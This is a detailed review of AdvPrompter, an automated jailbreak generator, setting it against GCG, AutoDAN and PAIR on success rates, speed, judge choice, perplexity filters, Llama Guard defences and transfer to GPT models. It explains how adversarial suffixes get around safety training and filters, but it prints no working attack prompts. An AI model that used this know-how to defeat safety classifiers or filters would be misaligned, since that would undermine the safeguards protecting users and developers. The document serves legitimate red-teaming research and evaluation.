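# The Reception of AdvPrompter Among Automated Jailbreak Methods

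## What AdvPrompter claimed in April 2024

AdvPrompter is a language model that writes short, readable additions to harmful requests to get a second, safety-trained language model to answer them instead of refusing. A group at Meta's AI research lab and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen built it as a testing tool. In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) claimed that the tool succeeded more often than earlier automated attacks and was about 800 times faster.

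Companies train their chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime, but the training works imperfectly. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give a response it was trained to refuse. Red-teaming means deliberately searching for jailbreaks so that the developer can fix weaknesses before somebody exploits them. At first people did this by hand, with role-plays and cover stories. Manual work is slow and misses some weaknesses, and by 2023 several groups had begun to automate the search.

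### The methods it was up against

Many automated methods leave the harmful request unchanged and add text after it, called an adversarial suffix. The methods differ in how much access they need to the model under attack, called the target model. White-box methods need its weights and gradients (calculations of how small changes in the input would change the output). Gray-box methods need only its output probabilities, and black-box methods need only the text of its replies.

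The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG needs white-box access because it uses gradients to improve a suffix piece by piece. It does this until the target model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing, on the theory that a model that starts by agreeing will usually continue. The suffix tends to look like gibberish, so a filter can spot it. An attacker can run the search for a single request, or over many requests at once to get a universal suffix that works with any of them.

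Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed *AutoDAN* to produce readable suffixes instead of gibberish. Like GCG, it uses gradients, but it writes the suffix from left to right, one token at a time, and chooses each token for both how natural the text sounds and how well it works as an attack. It shares GCG's drawback that every new suffix needs a new search.

Two different jailbreak methods are called AutoDAN. Paulus and colleagues used the one by Zhu and colleagues, whose paper also circulates under the title *Automatic and Interpretable Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. Some later papers that tested AdvPrompter used the one from *AutoDAN* by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024). Their 2023 preprint describes it as a hierarchical genetic algorithm, which varies and selects candidate prompts over many generations. AutoDAN scores from different papers may therefore be for different methods.

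PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), described in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), uses one language model to attack another. The attacking model proposes a prompt, the target replies, a judge scores the exchange, and the attacking model revises its prompt based on the reply. PAIR needs only black-box access to the target and produces prompts in ordinary prose, without searching for suffixes.

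AdvPrompter moves the search into a training phase. Paulus and colleagues alternate between finding suffixes that work against the target and training a generator to write similar ones, so each round starts from a better generator. This requires gray-box access to the target but does not need the target's gradients. After training, the generator takes one or two seconds to write a suffix for a new request, tailored to that request, whereas a universal suffix is the same for every request. The group also tried training the generator with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but this did not produce an effective attack.

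### Success rates on AdvBench

The main experiment used AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had compiled for GCG. Paulus and colleagues split its 520 instructions 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets. The test set has 104 requests, so each one accounts for nearly one percentage point. The team attacked six openly available models, always testing the generator on the model it had trained against.

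They report two numbers for each attack. ASR@k is the attack success rate when a request counts as broken if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and they give it for ten attempts and for one. The test-set figures, in percent, are as follows (ASR@10 / ASR@1, with GCG and AutoDAN in their universal form):

| Target model | AdvPrompter | AdvPrompter, warm start | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
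| Vicuna-7b | 87.5 / 33.4 | 85.6 / 35.6 | 82.7 / 36.7 | 84.9 / 63.2 |
| Vicuna-13b | 67.5 / 19.5 | 74.7 / 23.1 | 81.2 / 29.4 | 78.4 / 23.1 |
| Llama2-7b | 7.7 / 1.0 | 46.1 / 12.5 | 2.1 / 1.0 | 2.1 / 1.0 |
| Mistral-7b | 96.1 / 54.3 | 95.9 / 58.7 | 99.0 / 46.2 | 86.5 / 51.9 |
| Falcon-7b | 98.1 / 78.8 | 98.3 / 79.1 | 90.2 / 58.5 | 90.3 / 60.8 |
| Pythia-12b | 100.0 / 80.3 | 100.0 / 84.6 | 100.0 / 96.8 | 100.0 / 96.4 |

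Paulus and colleagues write that with ten attempts their method beats all baselines "in most cases". In their table, it wins outright on three of six models (Vicuna-7b, Llama2-7b and Falcon-7b), ties on Pythia-12b, and loses to GCG on Vicuna-13b and Mistral-7b. Its lead over AutoDAN on Vicuna-7b is only 2.6 points, or fewer than three requests out of 104, and the table gives averages over three training runs without a measure of spread.

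With a single attempt, AdvPrompter falls from first place to last on Vicuna-7b, far behind AutoDAN. It leads only on Mistral-7b and Falcon-7b. On Llama2-7b, all three methods score 1.0 unless AdvPrompter gets its warm start.

AdvPrompter's suffixes are individually weaker than AutoDAN's but more varied, so repeated attempts raise its success rate more. If every request had the same 33.4% chance of giving way, independently on each attempt, ten attempts would break 1 − 0.666¹⁰, or about 98% of them. AdvPrompter's actual ASR@10 was 87.5%, so some requests resist it repeatedly, but it achieves most of the expected gain. AutoDAN starts at 63.2%, which on the same assumption would mean practically 100% after ten attempts, but it reached 84.9% because its ten suffixes mostly succeed and fail on the same requests. Some of the gain from repeated attempts has little to do with AdvPrompter's training.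 Paulus and colleagues found that even the untrained base model, writing arbitrary continuations, broke more requests as the number of attempts rose.

The right k for ASR@k depends on the attacker. AdvPrompter defends ASR@10 because an attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for someone running the target model on their own machine. ASR@1 is probably the better guide against a hosted service that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests.

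Llama2-7b was the hardest target by a wide margin. Plain AdvPrompter scored 7.7/1.0 on it, while the warm-started version, whose generator first learned from suffixes found against the less resistant Vicuna-13b, scored 46.1/12.5. This is the most impressive result in the table, and it suggests that the generator has trouble learning from scratch when attacks on the target almost never succeed. However, the table includes no warm-started GCG or AutoDAN for comparison.

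It is also unclear how well the baselines were running. Zou and colleagues had reported that one universal GCG suffix, developed on 25 requests, broke 84% of held-out requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 98% on Vicuna-7B. The corresponding one-attempt figures in the AdvPrompter table are 1.0% and 36.7%. Gaps that large can't be due to chance, but differences in the system prompt, chat format, judge or search budget could explain them. In the July 2024 revision of their paper, Chao and colleagues also got a low figure for GCG on Llama-2, 2%, searching separately for each request and using a stricter judge. The low baseline may well have been measured honestly, but GCG's score evidently depends heavily on who runs it and how, so a lead over GCG in one laboratory's setup is weaker evidence than it looks.

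Paulus and colleagues did not include PAIR in the experiment. They only rated its success "medium" and AdvPrompter's "high" in a summary table near the start of their paper, without a number for either. The omission matters because PAIR is the most similar method. In that table, only PAIR and AdvPrompter are marked as adapting to the individual request, and both produce readable text without gradients. In their revised paper, Chao and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests on Vicuna-13B, against 56% for GCG, and on 4% on Llama-2, against 2% for GCG. Those figures can't be compared directly with AdvPrompter's results because they come from a different set of requests, a different judge and a budget of up to 90 queries per request, but they suggest that the "medium" rating should have been tested.

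### The speed claim

GCG took 20.6 minutes on average to find one suffix for one request, and AutoDAN took 22.9 minutes. AdvPrompter takes one or two seconds. At 1.5 seconds, it is about 820 times faster than GCG (1,236 seconds divided by 1.5), which is where a figure like 800 comes from.

The speed comparison leaves out training time. Co-author Brandon Amos's slides for a later talk on AdvPrompter explain the underlying idea of amortizing, which means spreading an upfront cost over time. Here the upfront cost is training the generator, which took 16 hours and 12 minutes on average for the 7-billion-parameter targets. A new target requires either training again or reusing the old suffixes, which may not work on it. Since the searches take 22.9 and 20.6 minutes per prompt, AdvPrompter breaks even with them after roughly 42 to 47 prompts, and searching is faster for fewer prompts than that.

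Past the break-even point, AdvPrompter's advantage grows slowly. Generating one prompt for each of the 104 test requests would take GCG about 36 hours, a little over twice as long as AdvPrompter takes with training included. Ten prompts per request would take GCG about 357 hours and AdvPrompter fewer than 17, a factor of about 21. The speedup approaches the full 800-fold only over a very large number of prompts. The calculation also favors AdvPrompter by ignoring that its training used two GPUs. If a GCG search uses one, the break-even point in GPU time doubles.

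A second gap may be more important. The claimed 800-fold speedup compares AdvPrompter with searches made for individual requests, while the success rates in the test table compare it with universal suffixes. Individual searches are slow but effective. On the Vicuna-7b training requests, GCG broke 99.1% in one attempt when it searched for each request separately, against 56.7% for AdvPrompter. Universal suffixes are weaker, but finding one takes only 5.6 hours with GCG or 6.0 with AutoDAN, and it can then be reused without more searching. That is about a third of the time it takes to train AdvPrompter, so an attacker who wants one attempt per request spends less time with a universal suffix, however many requests there are. AdvPrompter is faster only with ten attempts, because ten universal suffixes need ten searches, which take 56 to 60 hours in all. The case for AdvPrompter on speed therefore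 depends on the same choice of k as the case for it on success.

PAIR would also have been a harder rival on running time. Chao and colleagues' revision reports an average of 34 seconds per successful jailbreak on Vicuna-13B, at a cost of about three cents and with no GPU on the attacker's side. At that rate, PAIR would find more than 2,000 jailbreaks in the just over 20 hours it took to train AdvPrompter against a 13-billion-parameter target. Running times, like success rates, vary a lot between setups, and the same revision puts GCG at 1.8 hours per request, several times slower than Paulus and colleagues found. That figure would lower AdvPrompter's break-even point with GCG to about eleven prompts.

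### Two judges

All the success rates above depend on a judge, the rule or model that decides whether a reply counts as a jailbreak. The default judge in the AdvPrompter paper looks for keywords. According to *GuidedBench* (2025), judges of this type count an attack as failed if the reply contains any phrase from a list of typical refusals, and as successful otherwise.

Such a judge can miss successful attacks and count failed ones as successes, and Paulus and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, the target apologised but then supplied the harmful material, and the judge recorded a failure. In the second, the suffix had changed the meaning of the request, the target gave harmless advice on recognising bullying, and the judge recorded a success. Chao and colleagues measured these error rates for the original GCG keyword rule, which Paulus and colleagues adapted and extended. On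 100 exchanges that three human experts had labelled, the rule counted 23% of the failed attacks as successes and 16% of the successful attacks as failures.

False successes are a particular worry for this family of attacks. GCG, AutoDAN and AdvPrompter are all designed to make the target model begin its reply agreeably, and a keyword judge checks for little more than the absence of a refusal. A reply can therefore open agreeably and pass the judge but contain nothing useful. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that existing evaluation methods considerably overstated the success of jailbreaks compared with human judgment. They traced this partly to the attacks themselves, which tend to make the target less capable while getting past its safety training.

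Their alternative, StrongREJECT, has a language model judge whether the target refused, then rate how convincing and how specific the reply was, each from one to five. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints the grading instructions. *GuidedBench* gives the score as (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2, so an outright refusal scores zero and a vague reply scores low. Paulus and colleagues used a version scaled from 0 to 1. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) later supported the choice of StrongREJECT, finding that it performed consistently well on two datasets. It also found that the choice of judge can materially change conclusions about an attack.

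Paulus and colleagues regraded the replies of two target models with StrongREJECT. In each cell below, the keyword score stands before the arrow and the StrongREJECT score after it:

| Target model and attempts | AdvPrompter | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b, ten attempts | 87.5 → 72.8 | 82.7 → 69.0 | 84.9 → 71.7 |
| Vicuna-7b, one attempt | 33.4 → 22.7 | 36.7 → 46.0 | 63.2 → 51.7 |
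| Mistral-7b, ten attempts | 96.1 → 85.5 | 99.0 → 89.3 | 86.5 → 71.3 |
| Mistral-7b, one attempt | 54.3 → 35.1 | 46.2 → 41.4 | 51.9 → 23.4 |

The AdvPrompter paper concluded that grading with StrongREJECT lowers success rates by 10 to 15% for every method and leaves their ranking unchanged. That is right for ten attempts but wrong for one attempt on Mistral-7b, where AdvPrompter leads GCG by 54.3% to 46.2% under the keyword judge but trails it by 35.1% to 41.4% under StrongREJECT. The only other model on which AdvPrompter had led with a single attempt, Falcon-7b, was not regraded.

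The drop is not uniform for one attempt either. AutoDAN loses 28.5 points on Mistral-7b, while GCG gains more than nine on Vicuna-7b. GCG may have gained under the stricter judge because the keyword list had been rejecting replies that opened with an apology and then complied, or the figure may be an error in the table. In either case, the keyword judge favored some of the three methods over others, and switching judges helped GCG relative to AdvPrompter on both models in the one-attempt comparison.

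## Readable suffixes and perplexity filters

Two papers from 2023 showed that a filter can easily block GCG's gibberish suffixes. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, which scores how improbable an input is as text and rejects it if the score exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at the highest score of any request in AdvBench, so that no unmodified request would be rejected. The filter caught every GCG prompt, as did a second version that scores a prompt in windows of ten tokens, where a short stretch of gibberish stands out more. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks*, Alon and Kamfonas added prompt length as a second signal and also caught GCG's suffixes, but their detector failed on jailbreaks written by people.

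An automated attack that produces human-like text might therefore also get past a perplexity filter. Paulus and colleagues state flatly in the conclusion of their April 2024 paper that perplexity filters cannot detect AdvPrompter's suffixes. They base this claim on a column of perplexity scores.

### How perplexity works

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. For a suffix q of n tokens, added to a request x, the perplexity is

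PPL(q | x) = exp[ −(1/n) · Σ log p(qₜ | x, q₁, …, qₜ₋₁) ]

The sum runs over the n tokens, and p is the probability the scoring model assigned to each token, given the request and the preceding tokens. Perplexity equals one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities.

Suppose a suffix has four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0001, the fourth root of that is 0.1, and the perplexity is the inverse, 10. This means the scoring model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Replacing the first token with a bizarre one that has a probability of 0.00005 lowers the product to 0.00000001 and raises the perplexity to 100, so a single odd token can multiply the score of a short text by ten.

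### AdvPrompter's scores

Paulus and colleagues scored the suffixes with the base version of Llama2-7b, which has had no chat or safety training. The averages for each target model are as follows, with GCG and AutoDAN in their universal form:

| Target model | AdvPrompter | AdvPrompter, warm start | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 12.0 | 13.0 | 76.3 | 91,473 |
| Vicuna-13b | 15.9 | 16.9 | 79.0 | 104,750 |
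| Llama2-7b | 86.8 | 158.8 | 373.7 | 106,375 |
| Mistral-7b | 41.6 | 40.1 | 57.4 | 114,190 |
| Falcon-7b | 10.0 | 10.3 | 13.1 | 89,474 |
| Pythia-12b | 7.1 | 7.8 | 17.1 | 99,782 |

On Vicuna-7b, a typical token in an AdvPrompter suffix had a probability of about 1 in 12, compared with 1 in 76 for AutoDAN and 1 in 91,000 for GCG. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave them all the same probability would assign each 1 in 32,000. A typical GCG token was nearly three times less probable than that. A trained model puts most of its probability on a few sensible continuations and leaves very little for everything else, so a typical token drawn at random would also be expected to have a probability below 1 in 32,000.

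AdvPrompter's suffixes have the lowest perplexity on every target, but it is much higher on Llama2-7b, the only target that was hard to jailbreak. The warm start made AdvPrompter much more successful there, but it also raised perplexity from 86.8 to 158.8, about twelve times the warm-started score on Vicuna-7b. The suffixes that worked on Llama2-7b were therefore much less fluent than the headline figure of 12.0 suggests.

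The choice of scorer also favored AdvPrompter. The generator began as a copy of base Llama2-7b, and its training rewarded suffixes to which that model gave a high probability. A low perplexity score from Llama2-7b therefore shows that the training worked, but it is weaker evidence that the suffixes would pass a filter built on another model.

AutoDAN's perplexity scores can vary widely with the setup. *AutoDAN* reports a perplexity of 12 for its suffixes, scored with Vicuna-13B, while the table above lists 76.3 for AutoDAN and 12 for AdvPrompter on Vicuna-7b. The two AutoDAN figures come from separate runs of the attack, so the scoring model may not explain the whole gap, but AdvPrompter's sixfold lead over AutoDAN is not a fixed property of the two methods.

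In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem with a measure that doesn't depend on any particular language model, based on the frequencies of short token sequences in a trillion tokens of text. A simpler check is to measure perplexity with several models. *GASP* (2024), which presents a rival suffix generator, follows AdvPrompter's setup with Llama-2-7B but also scores its own suffixes with other models, and their perplexity stays low. Paulus and colleagues' main results use only one scoring model.

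### Fluent text and readable text

Paulus and colleagues treat low perplexity as a sign of human readability, but a suffix can have low perplexity without being readable. Of the three example suffixes in their results section, two break off in mid-sentence, and the third, the bullying example, changed the meaning of the request. All three are made of ordinary words in a plausible order, which is all that perplexity measures. Because it is computed token by token, it doesn't directly measure whether the whole text makes sense or whether the request has kept its meaning.

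Very low perplexity is also easy to get. *LIAR* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) skips the training and instead makes many attempts with suffixes from an off-the-shelf language model, such as the small and old GPT-2. It reports success rates comparable to AdvPrompter's, up to 99% on Vicuna-7b, with perplexity about ten times lower and sometimes as low as 2. Fluency is therefore not much of an achievement for AdvPrompter's training method, because language models produce fluent text by default. The hard part is making that text work as an attack in few attempts.

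A perplexity of 2, which means that a typical token had a probability of one half, is also unlike human writing. Zhu and colleagues found a median of 126 for ordinary users' prompts. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) reports 98.9 for prompts by human experts and about 17,500 for GCG's, both scored with GPT-2. Scores from different models aren't exactly comparable, but people evidently write less predictably than these attack generators do, so past a certain point a lower score indicates blander text rather than more natural text.

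### What happened when researchers ran the filter

The main text of the April 2024 paper reports no test with a filter. It gives average perplexity scores but no threshold, so it gives no false-alarm rate (the share of ordinary prompts that a filter wrongly rejects). In the abstract of the 2025 version, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Paulus and colleagues no longer mention perplexity filters and describe the suffixes only as human-readable.

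Other researchers have tested AdvPrompter against perplexity filters, and their results support the narrow claim that it withstands them. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, compared 17 jailbreak methods on 160 forbidden questions, with and without a perplexity filter. AdvPrompter's average success rate was 34% in both cases, while GCG's fell from 57% to 9% with the filter. Di et al. (2025), in *ProAdvPrompter*, report that a successor to AdvPrompter also withstands a perplexity defence.

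Even the less fluent suffixes for Llama2-7b would probably have passed a typical filter. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025), a study of how robust safety training is, used a perplexity threshold of 1,000, following Alon and Kamfonas. The Llama2-7b suffixes had an average perplexity of 158.8, so fewer than one in six could have scored 1,000 or more. This comparison is only a rough guide because the perplexities were computed with different models.

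A defender could lower the threshold, but the filter would then flag more ordinary users' prompts. Jain and colleagues' filter was lenient enough to let all of AdvBench through, and it still flagged about one in ten everyday prompts on average. Because attacks are rare in normal traffic, most of the prompts flagged at that rate would be harmless. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a filter that catches every attack and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will stop about 100 harmless prompts for each attack.

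Fluent attacks make the trade-off much harsher. Zhu and colleagues found that a filter would have to reject more than 90% of ordinary prompts to bring AutoDAN's success rate below 60%. AutoDAN's suffixes had a perplexity of 12, against a median of 126 for ordinary prompts, so any threshold low enough to catch them would also catch nearly all ordinary prompts. Even so, the filter in that experiment had an advantage because it scored the suffix alone, whereas a filter in a real product would receive the request and suffix together, with no boundary marked. AdvPrompter's perplexity of 12.0 on Vicuna-7b suggests that it would pose the same difficulty, although nobody has published the corresponding false-alarm curve. Chu and colleagues measured how often attacks got past their filter and how often they succeeded, but not how many ordinary prompts the filter stopped.

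Developers of deployed systems have met the same limits. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers tried perplexity thresholds against malicious instructions hidden in material that the model retrieves, such as emails. The thresholds worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text. The researchers add that a single threshold may not suit prompts on every topic. *GhostPrompt* (2026), which concerns models that take images as well as text, reports that a perplexity filter flagged almost all of its attack prompts but had an "unacceptably high" rate of false alarms.

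The division between readable and unreadable attacks is also less firm than the GCG result suggested. Jain and colleagues found that an attacker who also optimised for low perplexity could almost always pass the plain filter, though the windowed one was harder. Boreiko and colleagues adapted existing attacks to a common fluency limit and found that methods which normally produce high-perplexity text still beat those designed to be fluent. AdvPrompter's advantage over GCG in passing perplexity filters holds against GCG as first published, but is less clear against a version adapted to pass them.

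Fluent attacks are useful for more than evading filters. Hardy, Liu and colleagues argue in *ASTPrompter* that low-perplexity prompts are more likely to come up in normal use and more useful as negative examples in later training. For a red team looking for failures that real users might run into, this may be a better argument for AdvPrompter's design than filter evasion.

### Defences that judge content

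Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test AdvPrompter against a second model guarding the target's inputs and outputs. Chu and colleagues did. Their eight defences include several versions of Llama Guard, a family of Meta models that classify text as safe or unsafe by its content, and Prompt Guard, a smaller Meta model that looks for signs of an attack in the prompt. The average success rates, in percent, include these:

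| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 3 | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | 34 | 34 | 29 | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| GCG | 57 | 9 | 12 | 38 | 17 | 2 |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | 70 | 70 | 0 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| PAIR | 64 | 64 | 56 | 46 | 33 | 16 |

Prompt Guard barely affected AdvPrompter but completely stopped the genetic-algorithm method AutoDAN. Chu and colleagues attribute results like AutoDAN's to the recognisable pattern left by the human-written jailbreaks from which such methods start, whereas AdvPrompter doesn't start from any. Llama Guard 3 cut AdvPrompter's success by 65% and GCG's by 70%, so readable text did little better than gibberish against a filter that classifies content. The original Llama Guard reduced AdvPrompter's success by a larger proportion than GCG's.

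Among the remaining defences, OpenAI's moderation classifier had no effect on AdvPrompter. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly cut its success to 26%, a method that erases parts of the prompt and checks what is left cut it to 24%, and Llama Guard 2 cut it to 13%. With all eight defences in place, AdvPrompter kept about an eighth of its successes and PAIR a quarter. Both write natural prose without human-written seeds, so naturalness alone can't explain why PAIR kept more. The comparison has no figures for ordinary prompts, so it is unknown how running eight defences at once would affect them.

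AdvPrompter's starting figure of 34% is lower than the success rate Chu and colleagues measured with no attack at all. When they asked the same questions without a suffix, the five models on which they tested AdvPrompter answered about 40% of them. On Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, AdvPrompter succeeded 15% and 17% of the time, compared with 39% for the plain questions on each.

The scores by category for Llama 3.1 give a fairer picture. In eight of the sixteen categories, including malware, physical harm and privacy, the model refused at least 90% of the plain questions. AdvPrompter raised the average success rate in those categories from about 4% to 20%. In the other eight, including adult content and political activities, AdvPrompter lowered it from 74% to 14%. The attack worked where the model usually refused, but it spoiled many questions that the model would have answered anyway. Each category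 has only ten questions, so the individual figures are rough, but the difference between the two groups is large.

Chu and colleagues think that strongly trained models react against the added text itself. A suffix that changed the meaning of the question could have the same effect, and the published scores don't distinguish between the two explanations. In the perplexity test, the unchanged 34% shows that the filter let AdvPrompter's prompts through, but judging by the published scores, some of those successes were probably questions that needed no jailbreak.

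*Logit-Gap Steering* isolates the effect of fluency more directly by comparing different kinds of suffix under the same defence. Suffixes that resembled ordinary instructions did better than GCG-style ones against a perplexity filter, but this advantage disappeared when the defence checked the target's output instead. Llama Guard 3 blocked between 52% and 56% of responses whether the suffix was random, GCG-style or close to ordinary text, because it checked whether the response was harmful, not how the prompt was written.

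## Transfer to black-box models and tests by rival methods

AdvPrompter's main results come from generators trained against the same model they later attacked. This training requires the model's output probabilities, so an attacker who sees only the text of a chatbot's replies can't do it. Such an attacker usually turns to a transfer attack, which is developed on an open model and then tried on the closed one. Paulus and colleagues call this the most relevant setting in practice because so many deployed models are proprietary, and they claim that AdvPrompter does especially well in it.

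### The transfer experiment

Paulus and colleagues trained AdvPrompter, GCG and the AutoDAN of Zhu and colleagues against Vicuna-13b. They then tried the resulting prompts on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301) and GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613), and on several open models that they treated as closed. GCG and AutoDAN supplied universal suffixes, while AdvPrompter wrote a new suffix for each request. The experiment used AdvBench's 104 validation requests instead of its 104 test requests. Researchers normally use validation data to tune a method, so success rates on it can be slightly inflated.

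AdvPrompter beat both baselines on every target except Llama 2, which was again the hardest model to attack. Paulus and colleagues suggest this is because Meta had red-teamed Llama 2 heavily. AdvPrompter's lead was largest on the two OpenAI models. It was ahead there even with a single attempt per request, and its lead grew with ten.

AdvPrompter was the weakest attack on the test requests against Vicuna-13b, the source model, with either one attempt or ten. It was still the strongest against other models, so its success there can't be due to its strength against Vicuna-13b.

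The baselines may have been easy to beat on GPT-4. Liu and colleagues tested the same two OpenAI versions in their *AutoDAN* paper, also with a keyword judge. On GPT-3.5, GCG succeeded on 7% to 17% of requests, depending on the source model, and their genetic-algorithm method succeeded on 59% to 71%. On GPT-4, both succeeded on less than 1%. If GCG did as badly in the AdvPrompter experiment, a few successes would have been enough to beat it. Liu and colleagues' method would have been much harder to beat than GCG on GPT-3.5, but Paulus and colleagues did not include it.

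Paulus and colleagues also did not run GCG in the form its inventors recommend for transfer. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues developed suffixes on several models at once. A suffix developed on two Vicuna models succeeded on 34.3% of requests to GPT-3.5, and adding Guanaco models raised this to 47.4%. On an earlier version of GPT-4, however, adding them lowered the rate from 34.5% to 29.1%. Paulus and colleagues trained every method on one model, which makes the comparison even but leaves open whether AdvPrompter transfers better than GCG does at its best.

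### Does fitting the suffix to the request explain the result?

Paulus and colleagues attribute the result to the "adaptability and diversity" of AdvPrompter's prompts. A universal suffix has to work with every request, so it can't refer to the content of any of them. AdvPrompter can fit its continuation to each request's subject and grammar, which may make a model that has not been exposed to the attack more likely to treat the whole text as an ordinary request.

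Diversity can't explain the lead with one attempt, because each request then gets only one suffix. Adaptation could, but AdvPrompter also differs from the baselines in other ways, including readability. In *AutoDAN*, Zhu and colleagues transferred their attack from Vicuna-7B to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure service, and they credit readable text for its advantage over GCG. But on GPT-3.5, Azure's own prompt filter let through fewer of AutoDAN's readable prompts (79.4%) than of GCG's (90%).

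Comparing AdvPrompter with AutoDAN comes closer to isolating the effect of adapting suffixes to the request, since both produce readable suffixes but only AdvPrompter adapts them. However, AdvPrompter's suffixes for Vicuna-13b were also much more fluent than AutoDAN's, and the two methods search for suffixes differently. Any of these differences could affect transfer.

Chance also affects the baselines' scores more. With one attempt, a baseline uses the same universal suffix on all 104 requests, so if GPT-4 happens to resist that suffix, most of the requests will fail together. AdvPrompter uses a different suffix for each request. This doesn't give AdvPrompter a higher expected score, but a baseline's score from one or a few suffixes could be far from its long-run average.

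The most serious problem with the transfer results is that they rest on keyword matching, since Paulus and colleagues report no StrongREJECT scores for them. Keyword matching can count a harmless answer as a success when the suffix has made the request harmless. Such a suffix should transfer almost perfectly, because nearly any chatbot will answer a harmless request. A suffix written for one request can also change its meaning more easily than a universal suffix can change the meaning of 104 different requests. Some of AdvPrompter's lead on the OpenAI models could therefore consist of harmless answers.

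A better test would attach each of AdvPrompter's suffixes to a different request and grade the replies by content. If success fell sharply, the likely explanation would be that AdvPrompter adapts each suffix to its request. The April 2024 paper has no such comparison, so it doesn't show why AdvPrompter's prompts did better on these models under a keyword judge.

### Other groups' tests on closed models

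In the abstract of the 2025 version, Paulus and colleagues still claim that the attack transfers to closed models. Outside tests have had mixed results.

*AmpleGCG-Plus* (Kumar, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents a rival generator that writes gibberish suffixes in the style of GCG. For comparison, Kumar, Liao and colleagues trained their own AdvPrompter against Vicuna-13B, using the original paper's settings, and tried 200 of its prompts for each of 50 AdvBench requests. AdvPrompter succeeded on two of the 50 requests (4%) on each of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

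The rival generator reached 18% on GPT-4o and 24% on GPT-4o-mini, or nine and twelve requests. The sample is small, and on GPT-4o alone the gap between two and nine could conceivably be due to chance, but the rival scored higher on both models. Kumar and colleagues counted a reply only if both a HarmBench classifier and GPT-4 classified it as harmful. This strict standard would remove most of the harmless answers that a keyword judge lets through.

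The comparison was uneven because AdvPrompter had trained against a single model, whereas the rival had learned from suffixes that broke four models at once, which should help with transfer. Kumar and colleagues did not test AdvPrompter on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so their result doesn't directly contradict the original one. But it shows that the original recipe, with 20 times as many attempts, achieved very little on OpenAI's next generation of models under a strict judge.

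*Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts* (2025) reports far higher rates on GPT-4o. It tests AdvPrompter trained against two open models, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b, and gives two success rates for each. On the higher measure, the rate on GPT-4o was 86.5% with one source model and 24.0% with the other. On the lower measure, the rates were 25.0% and 3.8%.

Neither source model was consistently better. The one that gave 86.5% on GPT-4o gave 1.9% on GPT-4 and 32.7% on GPT-3.5, while the other gave 14.4% on GPT-4 and 85.6% on GPT-3.5. It is hard to see why the same generator almost always failed on GPT-4 but usually succeeded on GPT-4o. Bias against AdvPrompter can't explain the difference, because the 86.5% was higher than the 75.0% that the paper's own method achieved from the same source model.

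The paper also compares AdvPrompter with AutoDAN, apparently Liu and colleagues' method, since it starts from templates. On the higher measure, AdvPrompter did better in four of the six combinations of source and target. This gives some support to the claim that AdvPrompter transfers well, but the choice of source model mattered at least as much as the choice of attack.

### Other groups' tests on open models

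In *DiffusionAttacker*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) compared their attack with five others on four open models, using 900 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. AdvPrompter was the fastest of the six, at 22 to 28 seconds per jailbreak prompt, but had the lowest success rate on every model. It succeeded on 61% to 75% of requests by keyword matching, and on 38% to 54% when GPT-4o judged whether the reply was harmful and answered the request.

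The speed advantage was also much smaller than Paulus and colleagues had claimed. GCG took between 212 and 282 seconds, so AdvPrompter was about eight to eleven times faster rather than 800. This may be because Wang and colleagues counted the time for several attempts, as ten suffixes at two seconds each would take 20 seconds.

Wang and colleagues attribute AdvPrompter's speed to "pre-trained static prompts". This describes the method poorly, because AdvPrompter samples a new suffix for each request and can produce a different one each time. Elsewhere they correctly describe it as a model that generates suffixes. They may have meant that the generator stays fixed after training, while their own attack keeps adjusting each prompt to the target. They also found that AdvPrompter's prompts were more varied than those of GCG and both AutoDAN methods on all four models, which is inconsistent with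 static prompts and independently supports the diversity Paulus and colleagues claimed.

Di et al. built ProAdvPrompter on AdvPrompter and published it at ICLR in 2025. They argue that the original has a low success rate and often avoids a refusal by making the request harmless. In one of their examples, the suffix turned a request about a bomb into a request for a cake recipe, which the target model supplied. In another, a request for a racist website led the model to describe a website that promoted cultural understanding.

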